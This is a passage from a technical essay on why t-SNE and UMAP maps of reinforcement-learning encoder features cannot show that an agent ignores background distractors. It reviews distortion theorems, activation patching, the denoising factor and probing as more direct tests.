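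Another of Chari and Pachter's experiments is even closer to the encoder plots, and the reply doesn't address it. Biologists often merge data from two experiments and colour the map by experiment. If the colours mix, they conclude that the merging method has removed the differences between experiments, much as Liu and colleagues concluded from mixed background colours that CBM filters out the background. Chari and Pachter checked the mixing in the full data by counting how many of each cell's nearest neighbours came from the same experimental condition. In one case the map made well-mixed data look more separated, and in another it showed completely unmixed groups as well mixed.

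They also compared two merging methods that mixed the data about equally well. On the UMAP maps, one method seemed to mix the data thoroughly and the other hardly at all, and t-SNE produced similar distortions. Ranking encoders by how well the backgrounds mix on their maps could mislead in the same way.

### The number of features and PCA

How well t-SNE hides the noise depends on $d$, through the relative spread $\sqrt{2/d}$:

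- 1,000 features: 4.5%
- 100 features, the size of T2RD's task-relevant vector: 14%
- 50 features, the size Luo and colleagues use for most agents: 20%
- 2 features: 100%

With 50 features, we can raise $\sigma$ to 0.45 so that the noise still adds 20 to the average squared distance. Same-state squared distances then have a standard deviation of about 4, and different-state ones average 45 with a standard deviation of about 7.5. The ten groups should still be visible but would probably be looser, with a few stray frames between them. With only a handful of features, the noise no longer adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and a map can show it as blur.

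The effect of the noise depends on how many directions it occupies, which can be far fewer than the number of features. If the noise has variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along its principal directions, its effective dimension is $(\sum\lambda_k)^2/\sum\lambda_k^2$. This equals $d$ when all the variances are equal and 1 when all the noise lies along one direction. If an encoder records only the overall brightness of the background, the noise lies nearly along one direction. Brightness then adds a different amount to each pair's squared distance, so the shift property doesn't hide it. If it is strong enough, it can stretch or split the groups in the map.

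Running PCA before t-SNE can itself remove noise. In the example with 1,000 features and $\sigma = 0.1$, the differences between states have a variance of about 1.25 along each of nine directions, far more than the noise has along any direction. Reducing the features to 50 components would keep these differences and discard roughly three quarters of the noise. The distance between same-state frames would fall from 4.5 to a little over 2 before t-SNE was applied, so a clean map would partly be a result of the PCA.

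Bergam and colleagues tested PCA followed by t-SNE on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. Adding a constant to the squared distances now changed the map, so the exact equivalence no longer held, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps. For the single-cell data, Chari and Pachter found that PCA itself could distort or reverse the apparent mixing, and that leaving it out didn't solve the problem.

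### Small changes and distant outliers

The shift property also implies that datasets with nearly the same distances can produce very different maps. Data with any structure, clustered or not, have an impostor whose points are almost equidistant, so all these impostors have nearly the same distances. This leads to Theorem 5 of Bergam and colleagues. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce for a given number of points, and any tolerance $\epsilon$, there are two datasets whose corresponding squared distances agree to within a factor of $1\pm\epsilon$, one of which can produce the first map and the other the second. They demonstrated this by carefully changing the distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1%, which gave strikingly different pictures.

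Such changes are adversarial, and there is no reason to expect an ordinary encoder to produce them by accident. But an encoder that keeps a lot of high-dimensional noise does produce nearly equidistant features. Its t-SNE map then depends on small relative differences between distances, so two such encoders with similar distance matrices could have quite different maps.

Adding one point to a dataset can remove the clusters from its t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues showed this with 400 points sampled from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE separated the clusters clearly until they added a "poison point" at the average of all the points. With a noise variance of 1 per dimension, and ignoring the gap between the clusters, each sampled point is about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ from the average but about $\sqrt{4000} \approx 63$ from any other sampled point. The poison point is therefore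 the nearest neighbour of most points, and t-SNE gives it weight that would otherwise go to neighbours in the same cluster. At a perplexity of 1, it can receive all of that weight, and Bergam and colleagues prove that a clustered and an unclustered dataset can then become indistinguishable to t-SNE.

A blank frame between two episodes might have features near the average and so accidentally act as a poison point. Refitting the map a few times with some frames left out would be an easy way to check. UMAP was less affected than t-SNE by a single poison point, though several could still change its clusters considerably.

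By contrast, the map understates how far away outliers are. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). Their Theorem 9 shows that this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 on any stationary t-SNE map with many points, however extreme the outlier is in the data. t-SNE guarantees every point a minimum affinity, which pulls the outlier towards the rest. In practice the ratio rarely exceeded 0.2. On a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraud cases apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the others.

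This matters for an agent because a serious failure may affect only a few frames. Suppose that 39 of 40 backgrounds barely change the walker's features, but the last one moves them 1,000 units away, to a region the policy head was never trained on. A t-SNE map might place those frames at the edge of an ordinary group, where a reader could mistake them for normal members. UMAP is worse, since it tends to place outliers inside clusters. The largest distance between features of the same state, measured in the full feature space, would reveal the failure.

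### Clusters that t-SNE misses

A t-SNE map can also look disorganised when the features are well clustered. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, show this for five datasets, including space shuttle sensor readings and single-cell measurements. For each dataset, they sorted the rows of the affinity matrix that t-SNE receives by cluster and found clear blocks of high values, so the input contained the clusters. The maps still showed a single ball, a tangle or many small fragments.

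Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150 on the three smallest datasets, then changed the shape of the curve that t-SNE uses on the map. Neither change revealed the main clusters. Two better optimisation methods usually reached a lower loss but didn't produce a better picture. Stochastic cluster embedding, a different method, did show the clusters, although its maps had a higher t-SNE loss than the maps t-SNE produced. The problem therefore lies in what t-SNE minimises. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) also reports that a lower loss can go with a worse picture of the clusters, so the run with the lowest loss may not give the most faithful map.

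Stronger exaggeration does not reliably help. *Stochastic Cluster Embedding* (2021) kept the exaggeration factor at 12 throughout the run. On the shuttle data, this made some clusters easier to see but broke others into pieces.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether real data meet the conditions of the favourable theorems. In a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of same-cluster pairs had less affinity than Linderman and Steinerberger require. For two interlocking half-moons, a common test shape, 92% did, because points at opposite ends of a long curved cluster have almost no affinity. None of the datasets that Yang and colleagues checked met the separation condition of Arora and colleagues. The proofs therefore don't cover most real plots. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so t-SNE can still work well when they aren't met, and it often does on digits.

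The walker's features may well resemble the half-moons more than a set of round clusters. A stride is a continuous series of poses, so an ideal encoder would probably map it to a closed curve. t-SNE can have trouble even with simple curves. When Linderman and Steinerberger applied it with default settings to points along a straight line in three dimensions, the random start left the line tangled on the map.

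Yang and colleagues used datasets of between 58,000 and 11 million points, so such failures may be rarer in a plot of 400 frames from ten distinct states. Still, a messy map for a baseline is weak evidence that its encoder responds to the background. Papers that show a tidy map for their own agent and a messy one for the baseline need distance measurements for both.

### Encoders that ignore everything

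t-SNE ignores the overall scale of the features, so it also hides when an encoder maps every state to almost the same vector. If we shrink the cleaner encoder's features in the table by a factor of 10,000, the states are 0.0005 apart and the map still shows ten neat groups. Adding a large constant vector to all the features doesn't change the map either, since it cancels in every distance. A policy head might struggle to tell these features apart even though the map shows them in separate groups.

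A single tight cluster can also form from features that are far apart. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* proves that when four or more points are all the same distance apart, however large that distance is, the best possible two-dimensional map puts them all in exactly the same place. A similar theorem shows that for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, with equal bandwidths for all points, the best map puts nearly all of them in a tiny region, even though they are far apart. This won't always happen in practice, because gradient descent may stop at a different map. But if an encoder moved one state's features equally far in a new direction for each background, the points would be equidistant, and t-SNE could pull them together. The cluster could then look tight because the encoder responds strongly to every background.

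*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* shows t-SNE maps of encoder features in Pointmass, a task where a point moves around a plane. When the encoder trained without the loss term that keeps features diverse, it partly collapsed, and the map separated the states poorly. With that term, the map followed the layout of the plane much better.

The paper concludes from the poor map that the encoder fails to capture the layout and gives different states similar features. The map is some evidence that the encoder fails to capture the layout, because a faithful encoder should keep neighbouring positions together, although t-SNE can also fail to show structure that exists. The map can't establish that different states have similar features, because it would have stayed the same if training had shrunk all the distances between features by the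 same factor.

The evidence for similar features comes from the paper's cosine similarity measurements in Pointmass and three other simulated environments. The method rescales every feature vector to the same length, so it can distinguish states only by the direction of their vectors, which cosine similarity compares directly.

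## Does a tight cluster mean that the policy ignores the distractor?

The walker's actions may still depend on the video even if, for every pose, the features across forty videos lie close together in the full feature space. Behavioural invariance is the causal claim that changing the distractor $\xi$ while holding the state $s$ fixed leaves the action probabilities the same. A plot of the features does not include the policy head, which can magnify a small difference between features or discard a large one.

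A policy can use only the information in its features, but it may leave much of that information unused. The features contain information about the background if someone could tell from them which video was playing. The policy uses that information if changing the part of the features that encodes it changes the action.

Even careful recent measurements often cover only how much of the distractor the representation contains, and not whether the policy uses it. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) studies models that watch a video and infer what action was taken between two frames. It renders the same recorded movements with a different background video, so the body's physical state stays identical. The swap changed the representation of an existing model, LAOM, by up to 38%, with the largest change on the walker, and that of the paper's own method by 3% to 6%. The paper's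 representation clearly contains less of the background, but a controller built on it could still depend heavily on what remains, while one built on LAOM could ignore the background.

### Two features and two policy heads

Imagine an encoder with only two features. The second feature, $z_2$, records the walker's pose, and neighbouring poses are 1 apart. The first, $z_1$, is 0 in front of traffic and 0.05 in front of a beach. The policy head computes one action:

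$$a = 10\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2.$$

In a plot of these features, the two frames of each pose nearly overlap, and different poses are 20 times as far apart. But changing the video moves the action by $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, as much as changing the pose does.

In a second agent, the beach moves $z_1$ by 3 instead of 0.05, and the policy head is $a = 0.5\,z_2$. Frames with the same pose from different videos are now three times as far apart as frames with neighbouring poses. The plot therefore shows one group for each video, even though the action doesn't depend on the video.

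| Pose | Background | First agent: features | First agent: action | Second agent: features | Second agent: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | traffic | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| 1 | beach | (0.05, 1) | 1.0 | (3, 1) | 0.5 |
| 2 | traffic | (0, 2) | 1.0 | (0, 2) | 1.0 |
| 2 | beach | (0.05, 2) | 1.5 | (3, 2) | 1.0 |

When the first agent is in pose 1 in front of the beach, it takes the action that it would take in pose 2 in front of traffic. Someone who judged the agents by their plots would pick the wrong one.

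If the first agent trained with both videos, it probably wouldn't keep its large weight on $z_1$ for long, because it would repeatedly take the wrong action in front of one of the videos and lose reward. But if it trained in front of a single plain backdrop, $z_1$ would always be 0 and the weight of 10 would never affect an action, so nothing in training would reduce it. Agents on DMControl-GB are in this position because they see new backgrounds only in the test. An agent may also need a large weight because $z_1$ carries useful information about the body, which a new background then interferes with. This is quite realistic, since Zelezetsky and colleagues found that new backgrounds shift features along directions that also distinguish states.

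### A bound on the change in action

Small feature changes do guarantee small action changes if the policy head can't magnify them much. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which the head can stretch a distance between feature vectors, known as its Lipschitz constant. Then

$$\lVert a(z) - a(z_+)\rVert \le L\,\lVert z - z_+\rVert.$$

For the first agent, $L = \sqrt{10^2 + 0.5^2} = 10.01$, so the bound on the background's effect is 0.501, and the true effect is 0.5. For the second agent, $L = 0.5$ and the bound is 1.5, but the true effect is zero. A small bound is therefore good evidence of behavioural invariance, but a large bound is not evidence against it.

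To use the bound, a researcher needs the largest distance between features of the same state, the value of $L$, and a rough estimate of the largest change in action the task can tolerate. If the tolerance is 0.1 and $L = 10$, features of the same state must lie within 0.01 of each other. A t-SNE plot provides none of these numbers. It doesn't even show the distance, because t-SNE discards the scale of the features.

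$L$ is also hard to compute for a policy head with several layers. Multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors gives an upper limit, but it is usually far too high. If three layers each stretch distances by at most 4, the limit is 64, which allows a feature change of 0.05 to move the action by up to 3.2. That is no help for a single control in the DeepMind Control Suite, which runs from −1 to 1 and so can never change by more than 2. Differentiating the policy head at the recorded features gives a tighter estimate, but it holds only near those features. If the agent picks the best of several discrete actions, the bound applies only to their scores, and a tiny change can still switch the chosen action when the top two scores are nearly equal.

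### Similar returns with very different features

Freed and colleagues report the clearest real case of features that encode the background with no obvious loss of return. They compared VIBES with DreamerV3-12M, whose encoder learns partly by reconstructing the image, on two robot-arm tasks from the Realistic ManiSkill benchmark, lifting a cube and turning a tap. At the start of each episode, the simulator selects one of 88 real indoor scenes as the background and keeps it until the episode ends.

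For each of six training runs, Freed and colleagues encoded 50 episodes, or 5,000 frames, and found every frame's five nearest neighbours in the latent space. They left out frames from the same episode because these would have dominated the result. They counted how many neighbours had the same scene as the original frame.

| | VIBES | DreamerV3-12M |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with the same scene, Lift Cube | 8.0% | 40.9% |
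| Neighbours with the same scene, Turn Faucet | 5.6% | 41.0% |
| Return, Lift Cube | 562 | 607 |
| Return, Turn Faucet | 757 | 851 |
| Learned parameters | 3.3 million | 10.5 million |

An encoder that took no account of the scene would score about 1/88, or 1.1%. The top of the scale is well below 100%, because many scenes occur in only one of the 50 episodes and their frames can't have a neighbour with the same scene. If the simulator draws scenes independently and with equal probability, the chance that at least one of the other 49 episodes shares a given episode's scene is

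$$1 - (87/88)^{49} \approx 43\%.$$

DreamerV3's 41% is therefore close to what an encoder would score if it sorted frames entirely by scene. VIBES scores much nearer to chance but still five to seven times above it, so its features also contain some information about the scene.

DreamerV3 nevertheless earned a higher average return on both tasks than the agent with the better-organised latent space, although neither difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.25$ and $p = 0.11$). An agent whose features group almost completely by background can evidently still perform well, at least on familiar scenes.

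This doesn't establish that the two agents perform equally well, because, as Freed and colleagues point out, a $p$-value above 0.05 can't show that. The published intervals for the two agents imply that the 95% range for the difference extends from VIBES being 136 points worse to 45 points better on Lift Cube, and from 212 points worse to 24 points better on Turn Faucet.

The returns also don't show that DreamerV3's actions ignore the scene. Both agents were trained and tested on the same 88 scenes, so DreamerV3 could have learned a slightly different successful movement for each one. Freed and colleagues didn't test whether either agent's actions changed when the arm stayed fixed and the scene behind it changed. On the Distracting Control Suite, where the test videos were new, DreamerV3-12M averaged 277, compared with 701 for VIBES. This suggests that DreamerV3 may do poorly with new backgrounds,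 but the tasks are different, and the camera and colours also change.

The difference in size also complicates the comparison. A version of DreamerV3 with 0.7 million parameters scored only 435 on Lift Cube and 105 on Turn Faucet. Freed and colleagues suggest that VIBES does well with a third of the larger DreamerV3's parameters partly because it doesn't use capacity on backgrounds. This is plausible, but the agents also differ in architecture and training loss. DreamerV3 also had 203,000 interactions with the environment, about twice as many as VIBES, for roughly the same number of learning updates.

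Finally, the neighbour measure, like a plot, describes what the latent state contains. It rescales every latent dimension to the same variance, so all dimensions get equal weight, even though the policy head may rely on a few and ignore the rest.

### What the bisimulation theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues support DBC with a theorem as well as a t-SNE plot. They prove that partitioning observations with the bisimulation metric produces groups that correspond to the reward's causal feature set, the smallest set of variables needed to predict present and future reward. For the walker, this set includes the joint angles and velocities but not the video. They infer that reward predictions that are linear in these features will remain correct after an intervention on the distractor, such as a change from day to night.

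An encoder that reproduced the groups exactly would also make the policy ignore the video. But the theorem requires the exact metric, and a tight cluster on a t-SNE map doesn't show that the encoder learned it.

Zhang and colleagues do give a result that allows for error. Let $\epsilon$ be the size of the groups and $\mathcal{L}$ the largest gap, over all pairs of states, between the distance in feature space and the true bisimulation distance. Replacing states by their groups then changes the optimal value by at most

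$$\frac{2\epsilon + 2\mathcal{L}}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $c$ is the weight of the future term in the metric. (In this version, the reward term has weight $1-c$.) With $\gamma = c = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, distances can't exceed 1 and values can't exceed 100. The bound reaches 100 as soon as $\epsilon + \mathcal{L}$ is 0.005. An error of half a percent of the maximum distance, for a single pair of states, is therefore enough to make it useless. The bound also concerns value and not actions, and two states with the same optimal value can need different actions.

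Luo and colleagues explain why the metrics that agents learn in practice lack the guarantee. The policy-dependent metric that DBC approximates is guaranteed to ignore the distractor only if the policy already does, so using it to prove that the policy ignores the distractor would be circular.

Training adds further errors. The policy-dependent metric is defined for the current policy, but the sampled rewards come from stored experience, much of it collected by earlier versions of the policy. The predicted futures come from a learned model that makes mistakes. The value loss and the prediction loss also change the encoder, so the metric loss alone doesn't determine the features.

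The policy-dependent metric can merge states that the policy head must map to different actions. Suppose an arm must swing left to reach its target, and in a mirror-image state it must swing right. A policy that handles both equally well earns the same rewards at each step, so the distance between the two states is zero. The exact metric separates them because it compares the results of taking the same action in both. In DBC, the value loss should help to separate them, since it depends on the action. But if the encoder still placed such frames in a tight cluster, that would be a serious fault, and a plot coloured by value or reward wouldn't reveal it.

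Freed and colleagues prove that VIBES's training objective favours latent states that contain enough information to predict the reward and the next latent state. They note that this doesn't imply that the latent states exclude distractors, because an encoder that keeps the full history would also meet this condition. The pressure to discard the background comes from the latent state's limited capacity. Their theorems don't cover that effect, so they rely on experiments for it.

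### A lesson from saliency maps

Researchers have similarly inferred explanations from saliency maps, often with little other evidence. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

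Atrey and colleagues tested a distractor in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The distractor was the displayed score, which affects neither the reward nor the course of the game but was often as prominent in their saliency maps as the player's character. They altered the displayed score in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps or making it count down from 3,000, and averaged the results over 50 samples.

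The agent's total reward changed under all four alterations to the score, typically because the agent died early, so the policy was using the score. But the score's saliency over the episode stayed almost the same. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward, with coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27 across the four alterations. The saliency maps gave good reason to investigate the score, but they couldn't show how the agent would behave when the score changed.

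Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore rather than to explain, and stating claims so that an experiment can refute them. Each claim should give a visible pattern, the representation it suggests and the behaviour that should result. A claim based on a t-SNE plot could take the same form: frames with the same pose cluster together whatever the video, which suggests that the encoder represents the pose and not the video, so the walker should choose the same actions when the video changes. A researcher can test the prediction about actions directly, without a plot.

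### Swapping the background and comparing actions

The direct test uses the same crossed set of states and backgrounds as a good plot, but runs it through the policy head as well as the encoder. For each state, it compares the action distributions $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid x_+)$ in front of two backgrounds. One suitable measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta\mu$, the divergence is

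$$\frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For the shift of 0.5 in the two-feature example, this is 12.5 if $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.125 if $\sigma = 1$. In the second case, the agent's own randomness nearly hides the shift in any single action, but a consistent bias can still push the walker off course over hundreds of steps. So it helps to report the shift in the mean action too, next to the typical shift between different states. In the example both shifts are 0.5, so the background affects the mean action as much as the pose does.

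The estimated value is worth recording too, but it can't replace the action. Suppose an agent like DQN gives two actions the values 5.0 and 4.9 when the background shows traffic. If a beach background changes the values to 7.0 and 6.9, it strongly affects the estimates but not the choice of action. If it changes them to 4.9 and 5.0, the highest value stays the same but the agent picks the other action.

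Comparing single steps makes the cause of a difference clear because the state is the same with each background. In a live episode, the first changed action leads to a different state, and later differences may come from that state as much as from the background. But only live episodes show whether the initial change affects the return, so both tests are useful. Atrey and colleagues expect repeated interventions to work poorly on agents with memory, because these agents can remember earlier interventions. Replaying a whole history with each background, and resetting the memory between replays, avoids this problem.

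### Patching features from one run into another

If the action changes, activation patching can help find the features responsible. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that this part can be a whole layer, a single neuron or a subspace (a chosen set of directions in the activity).

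In the two-feature example, the researcher would run the walker in pose 1 in front of traffic and replace only $z_1$ with its value from the beach run. The first agent's action would change by 0.5, and the second agent's would stay the same. Replacing both features would add nothing to the simple swap in an agent without memory, because it would just reproduce the beach action. In an agent with memory, replacing all the current features while keeping the stored memory separates the effect of the current image from the effect of earlier ones.

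With 50 features, the background is unlikely to occupy exactly one. A researcher can subtract each state's average features, find the main directions in which the remainder varies with the background, and patch only those. The result is often expressed as a share of the total effect:

$$\frac{a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{traffic}}}{a_{\text{beach}} - a_{\text{traffic}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the patched directions reproduce the whole effect, and 0 means they reproduce none. Scores can fall outside this range because a patch can overshoot or push the output the other way, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes for patching scores in general. If the background has no effect on the action, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined, so the raw change should be reported as well.

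*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies patching to robot controllers that combine a vision-language model with an "action expert" that produces the movement. It replaces the information that selected layers of the action expert receive, leaves the vision-language model's computation unchanged, and measures how far the robot's trajectory shifts. The original and patched runs use the same random noise, so a difference between them can't be due to chance. Tests on agents that sample their actions need the same precaution.

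Studies of other agents show that sometimes only part of a network's internal activity drives its behaviour. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), agents with memory typically needed about 250 steps to settle into a solution to a navigation task, but only about 50 when they started with a memory state copied from a run that had already settled. The paper divided this memory state using canonical correlation analysis, which finds strongly correlated directions in two sets of variables, and masked or scrambled different parts of it. Disrupting the strongly correlated directions removed the speed-up, while the weakly correlated ones were irrelevant to the task. A t-SNE plot of the full memory state would combine both kinds of direction.

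*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) edits the internal activity of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, to try to make the agent follow a different plan. The edits use directions from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read the agent's plans from its activity. Edits to the player's route succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's route succeeded 56% to 81% of the time. With randomly initialised probes, the rates were 28% to 34% for the player and 4% to 32% for the box. Without this control, a success rate of 30% could have looked like a real effect.

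*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) takes a two-step procedure from this kind of work on Sokoban and chess, in which a probe first shows that the information is present and an intervention then tests whether the network relies on it. Those studies looked for plans rather than background videos, but the procedure also applies to the walker. The first step would be to identify the video from the features with a probe, and the second would be to change the part of the features that encodes the video and see whether the action changes.

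*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that patching can move correlated variables together and create internal states that the network would never produce on its own. Copying features between two frames with the same pose reduces both risks, and patching unrelated directions of the same size provides a control. If patching one set of directions has no effect, the background may still reach the policy through other directions. Swapping the whole background avoids this problem because it changes every feature that depends on the video at once.

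## Which measurements test invariance more directly?

Swapping the background and comparing actions tests the policy, but it doesn't show how much information about the background the encoder keeps. Researchers can measure that directly in the full feature vectors, without a t-SNE plot. Different measurements can give conflicting results for the same encoder, because some record how far the features move when the background changes and others record what a classifier can infer about the background from the features.

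### The denoising factor

Luo and colleagues score encoders with the denoising factor, or DF. They take a frame $x$ that the agent meets during evaluation, the anchor, and compare it with two other kinds of frame. A positive example $x_+$ shows the same task-relevant state with a newly drawn distractor. A negative example $x_-$ is a random frame from the same agent's behaviour, which usually shows a different state. With $\phi$ for the encoder,

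$$\text{Pos} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_+)\rVert, \qquad \text{Neg} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_-)\rVert, \qquad \text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg}-\text{Pos}}{\text{Neg}+\text{Pos}}.$$

Each anchor has 16 positive and 16 negative examples. If the distractor is a video, a positive example shows the anchor's pose in front of a random frame from it, so the simulator must be able to combine any pose with any background.

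DF is 1 if changing the distractor never moves the features. It is 0 if changing the distractor moves them as far, on average, as switching to a random frame. Other values are easier to interpret as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{Neg}}{\text{Pos}} = \frac{1+\text{DF}}{1-\text{DF}}.$$

Random frames are three times as far apart as frames with the same state at a DF of 0.5, and 19 times as far apart at 0.9.

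The two example encoders, one of which keeps much more noise, have nearly identical t-SNE maps but very different scores. If their ten states are equally common, a random frame shares the anchor's state one time in ten. Neg is therefore $0.1 \times \text{Pos} + 0.9 \times D$, where $D$ is the distance between frames with different states.

| | Noise of 0.001 per feature | Noise of 0.1 per feature |
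|---|---|---|
| Pos | 0.045 | 4.47 |
| $D$ | 5.00 | 6.71 |
| Neg | 4.50 | 6.48 |
| DF | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Because DF is built from averages, it can hide a rare failure. Suppose the cleaner encoder is tested on 40 videos and fails on one, which moves the features 5 units in a direction that no other video moves them. That video moves the features as far as a change of state would, but the overall DF is still 0.88. The largest same-state distance should therefore be reported alongside DF.

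DF also depends on which states the policy visits. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy can significantly inflate DF by frequently returning to similar states under different noise. With a fixed encoder, however, returning to the same states lowers DF. If the agent visited so few states that half of all random pairs shared one, the noisy encoder's Neg would fall to 5.59 and its DF to 0.11. Any inflation would therefore have to come from training, perhaps because an encoder that sees a few states with many distractors learns to handle those states well. Either way, a difference in DF between two agents may come from their policies rather than their encoders.

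### Testing one loss at a time

Luo and colleagues remove the influence of the policy by having a single agent collect all the data. This agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and has its own encoder. A separate encoder learns from the same data with one chosen loss and never affects the agent's actions. They can therefore score every loss on data collected in the same way.

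They used this isolated test to compare the losses of five methods that learn a behavioural distance, including DBC, with a simpler loss called self-prediction:

$$J = -\log P\big(\bar\phi(x') \mid \phi(x), a\big).$$

Here $P$ is a learned model that predicts the next frame's features from the current features and the action. The bar means that training treats the next features as a fixed target.

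The distance losses filtered out some noise on their own, but less than self-prediction did. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally didn't raise DF, and adding reward prediction raised it only slightly. MICo can assign a nonzero distance to two frames with the same state, and its DF was relatively low, as its theory suggests.

These results affect how we should interpret the DBC map because DBC trains its encoder with self-prediction and reward prediction as well as the bisimulation loss. Even a perfectly invariant DBC encoder wouldn't show that the bisimulation loss caused the invariance.

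The isolated test covered six tasks in which the agent observes a list of physical measurements with random numbers added, not an image. Self-prediction may do less well against a background video, which is predictable, than against these random numbers, which were new at every step.

Layer normalisation often made more difference than the choice of distance loss. This operation shifts and rescales each feature vector $\psi$ using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of its own entries:

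$$\text{LayerNorm}(\psi) = \alpha \odot \frac{\psi-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. On the same six tasks, it improved both DF and return for most methods. DeepMDP, which uses self-prediction and reward prediction but no distance loss, improved from a return of 168 to 926 on the harder of two finger-turning tasks. There were exceptions, such as the plain SAC agent on the running task, whose return fell from 635 to 535. In the isolated test, layer normalisation raised DF substantially for self-prediction and only modestly for the distance losses.

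Part of the improvement may come from the arithmetic of layer normalisation, which almost completely removes the effect of a distractor that adds the same amount to every feature or multiplies them all by the same factor. A comparison between two encoders is hard to interpret if only one uses layer normalisation.

### Naming the background from the features

A background probe tests whether the features contain information about the distractor. The researcher freezes the encoder, trains a small classifier to predict which background video is playing from the features, and tests it on new frames. A state probe works the same way but is trained to predict the true state, such as the joint angles.

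Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Induced Representation Learning*, used both probes on the walker in front of natural videos. They compared encoders trained with task information, such as rewards or a trained policy's actions, with encoders trained without it, for example by reconstructing images. The video probe identified the background video perfectly from the features learned without task information, but less accurately from the task-trained features. The state probe recovered the joint states more accurately from the task-trained features. The task-trained encoders had therefore selectively discarded background information.

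Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, compared six methods. Their own method, CRESP, trains the encoder to predict the distribution of rewards that would follow a fixed sequence of actions. They collected 100,000 transitions from 800 episodes with 20 backgrounds the encoders had never seen. They then trained a three-layer network on 80,000 of the transitions to name the background, and measured its cross-entropy on the other 20,000. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives to the correct background.

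The cross-entropy sets a lower limit on the mutual information $I$ between the features $z$ and the background $\xi$:

$$I(z;\xi) \;\ge\; H(\xi) - \text{cross-entropy}.$$

$H(\xi)$ is the entropy of the backgrounds, which is $\ln 20 = 3.00$ for 20 equally common backgrounds. A probe that guesses blindly has a cross-entropy of 3.00, so the lower limit on the information in the features is zero. A cross-entropy of 1.00 would mean that the features contain at least 2.00 units of information about the background, enough to narrow the 20 candidates to about three.

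Features from CRESP and a later version of it contained the least background information of the six methods, and the most information about the true state. A simpler variant predicted the rewards themselves instead of their distribution, and its features contained almost as much background information as those of variants that learned to match each frame with a later one. This is surprising, because the rewards that follow a fixed action sequence don't depend on the background. Evidently, an encoder can keep background information even when its training target doesn't depend on the background. Wang and colleagues also show t-SNE maps in which frames with similar states group together, but the probes allow a much more precise comparison.

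How the researcher splits the data can strongly affect a probe's score. Each of the 800 episodes contributed 125 transitions on average. If Wang and colleagues picked the 80,000 training transitions individually at random, about 100 per episode went into the training set, and nearly every test frame had a close neighbour there. A probe could then identify an episode from the robot's movements and output the background it had learned for that episode, even if the encoder had removed the background completely. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes models for robot control, avoids this problem by keeping whole episodes together when it splits the data.

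Even when each episode is kept together in the train-test split, a probe can beat chance at predicting the background from the features of an encoder that ignores the background perfectly. If the walker falls over more often in front of the beach, for example, its pose predicts the background. A crossed design removes this correlation by pairing every pose with every background.

### Failed probes and successful probes

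Information may be present even when a probe fails to find it. The inequality above gives only a minimum, and a better probe might find more. Suppose two features each equal 1 or −1, equally often for either background. Their signs match when the background is traffic and differ when it is a beach. Any weighted sum of the two has the same average for both backgrounds, so a logistic-regression probe gives each background a probability of one half. A policy head with a hidden layer can easily compute whether the signs match. Probes can also fail because of too little data or poor training. A probe should therefore be at least as flexible as the policy head, and it helps to try several.

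A probe should also take the same input vector as the policy. Freed and colleagues' agent, VIBES, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each dimension of its latent state. A probe trained on the latent state without this noise might detect small background differences that the noise masks in the policy's input.

A successful probe shows that the features contain information about the background, but not how much the background changes them. In the earlier example, each of 40 photographs adds its own fixed vector to the features. With enough training data, a probe can identify every photograph in new combinations of the same states and photographs, whether the vectors have a strength of 0.1 or 0.001 per feature. But DF would be 0.19 at the first strength and 0.98 at the second.

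A probe's success doesn't prove that the policy uses the information either. In the earlier example with two features and two policy heads, a probe could identify the video perfectly from either agent's features, although only one agent acted differently when the video showed the beach.

### Has the encoder kept the state?

A background probe can't expose a useless encoder that gives every frame the same vector, because the probe can only guess. (The encoder's DF is zero divided by zero, so it has no score.)

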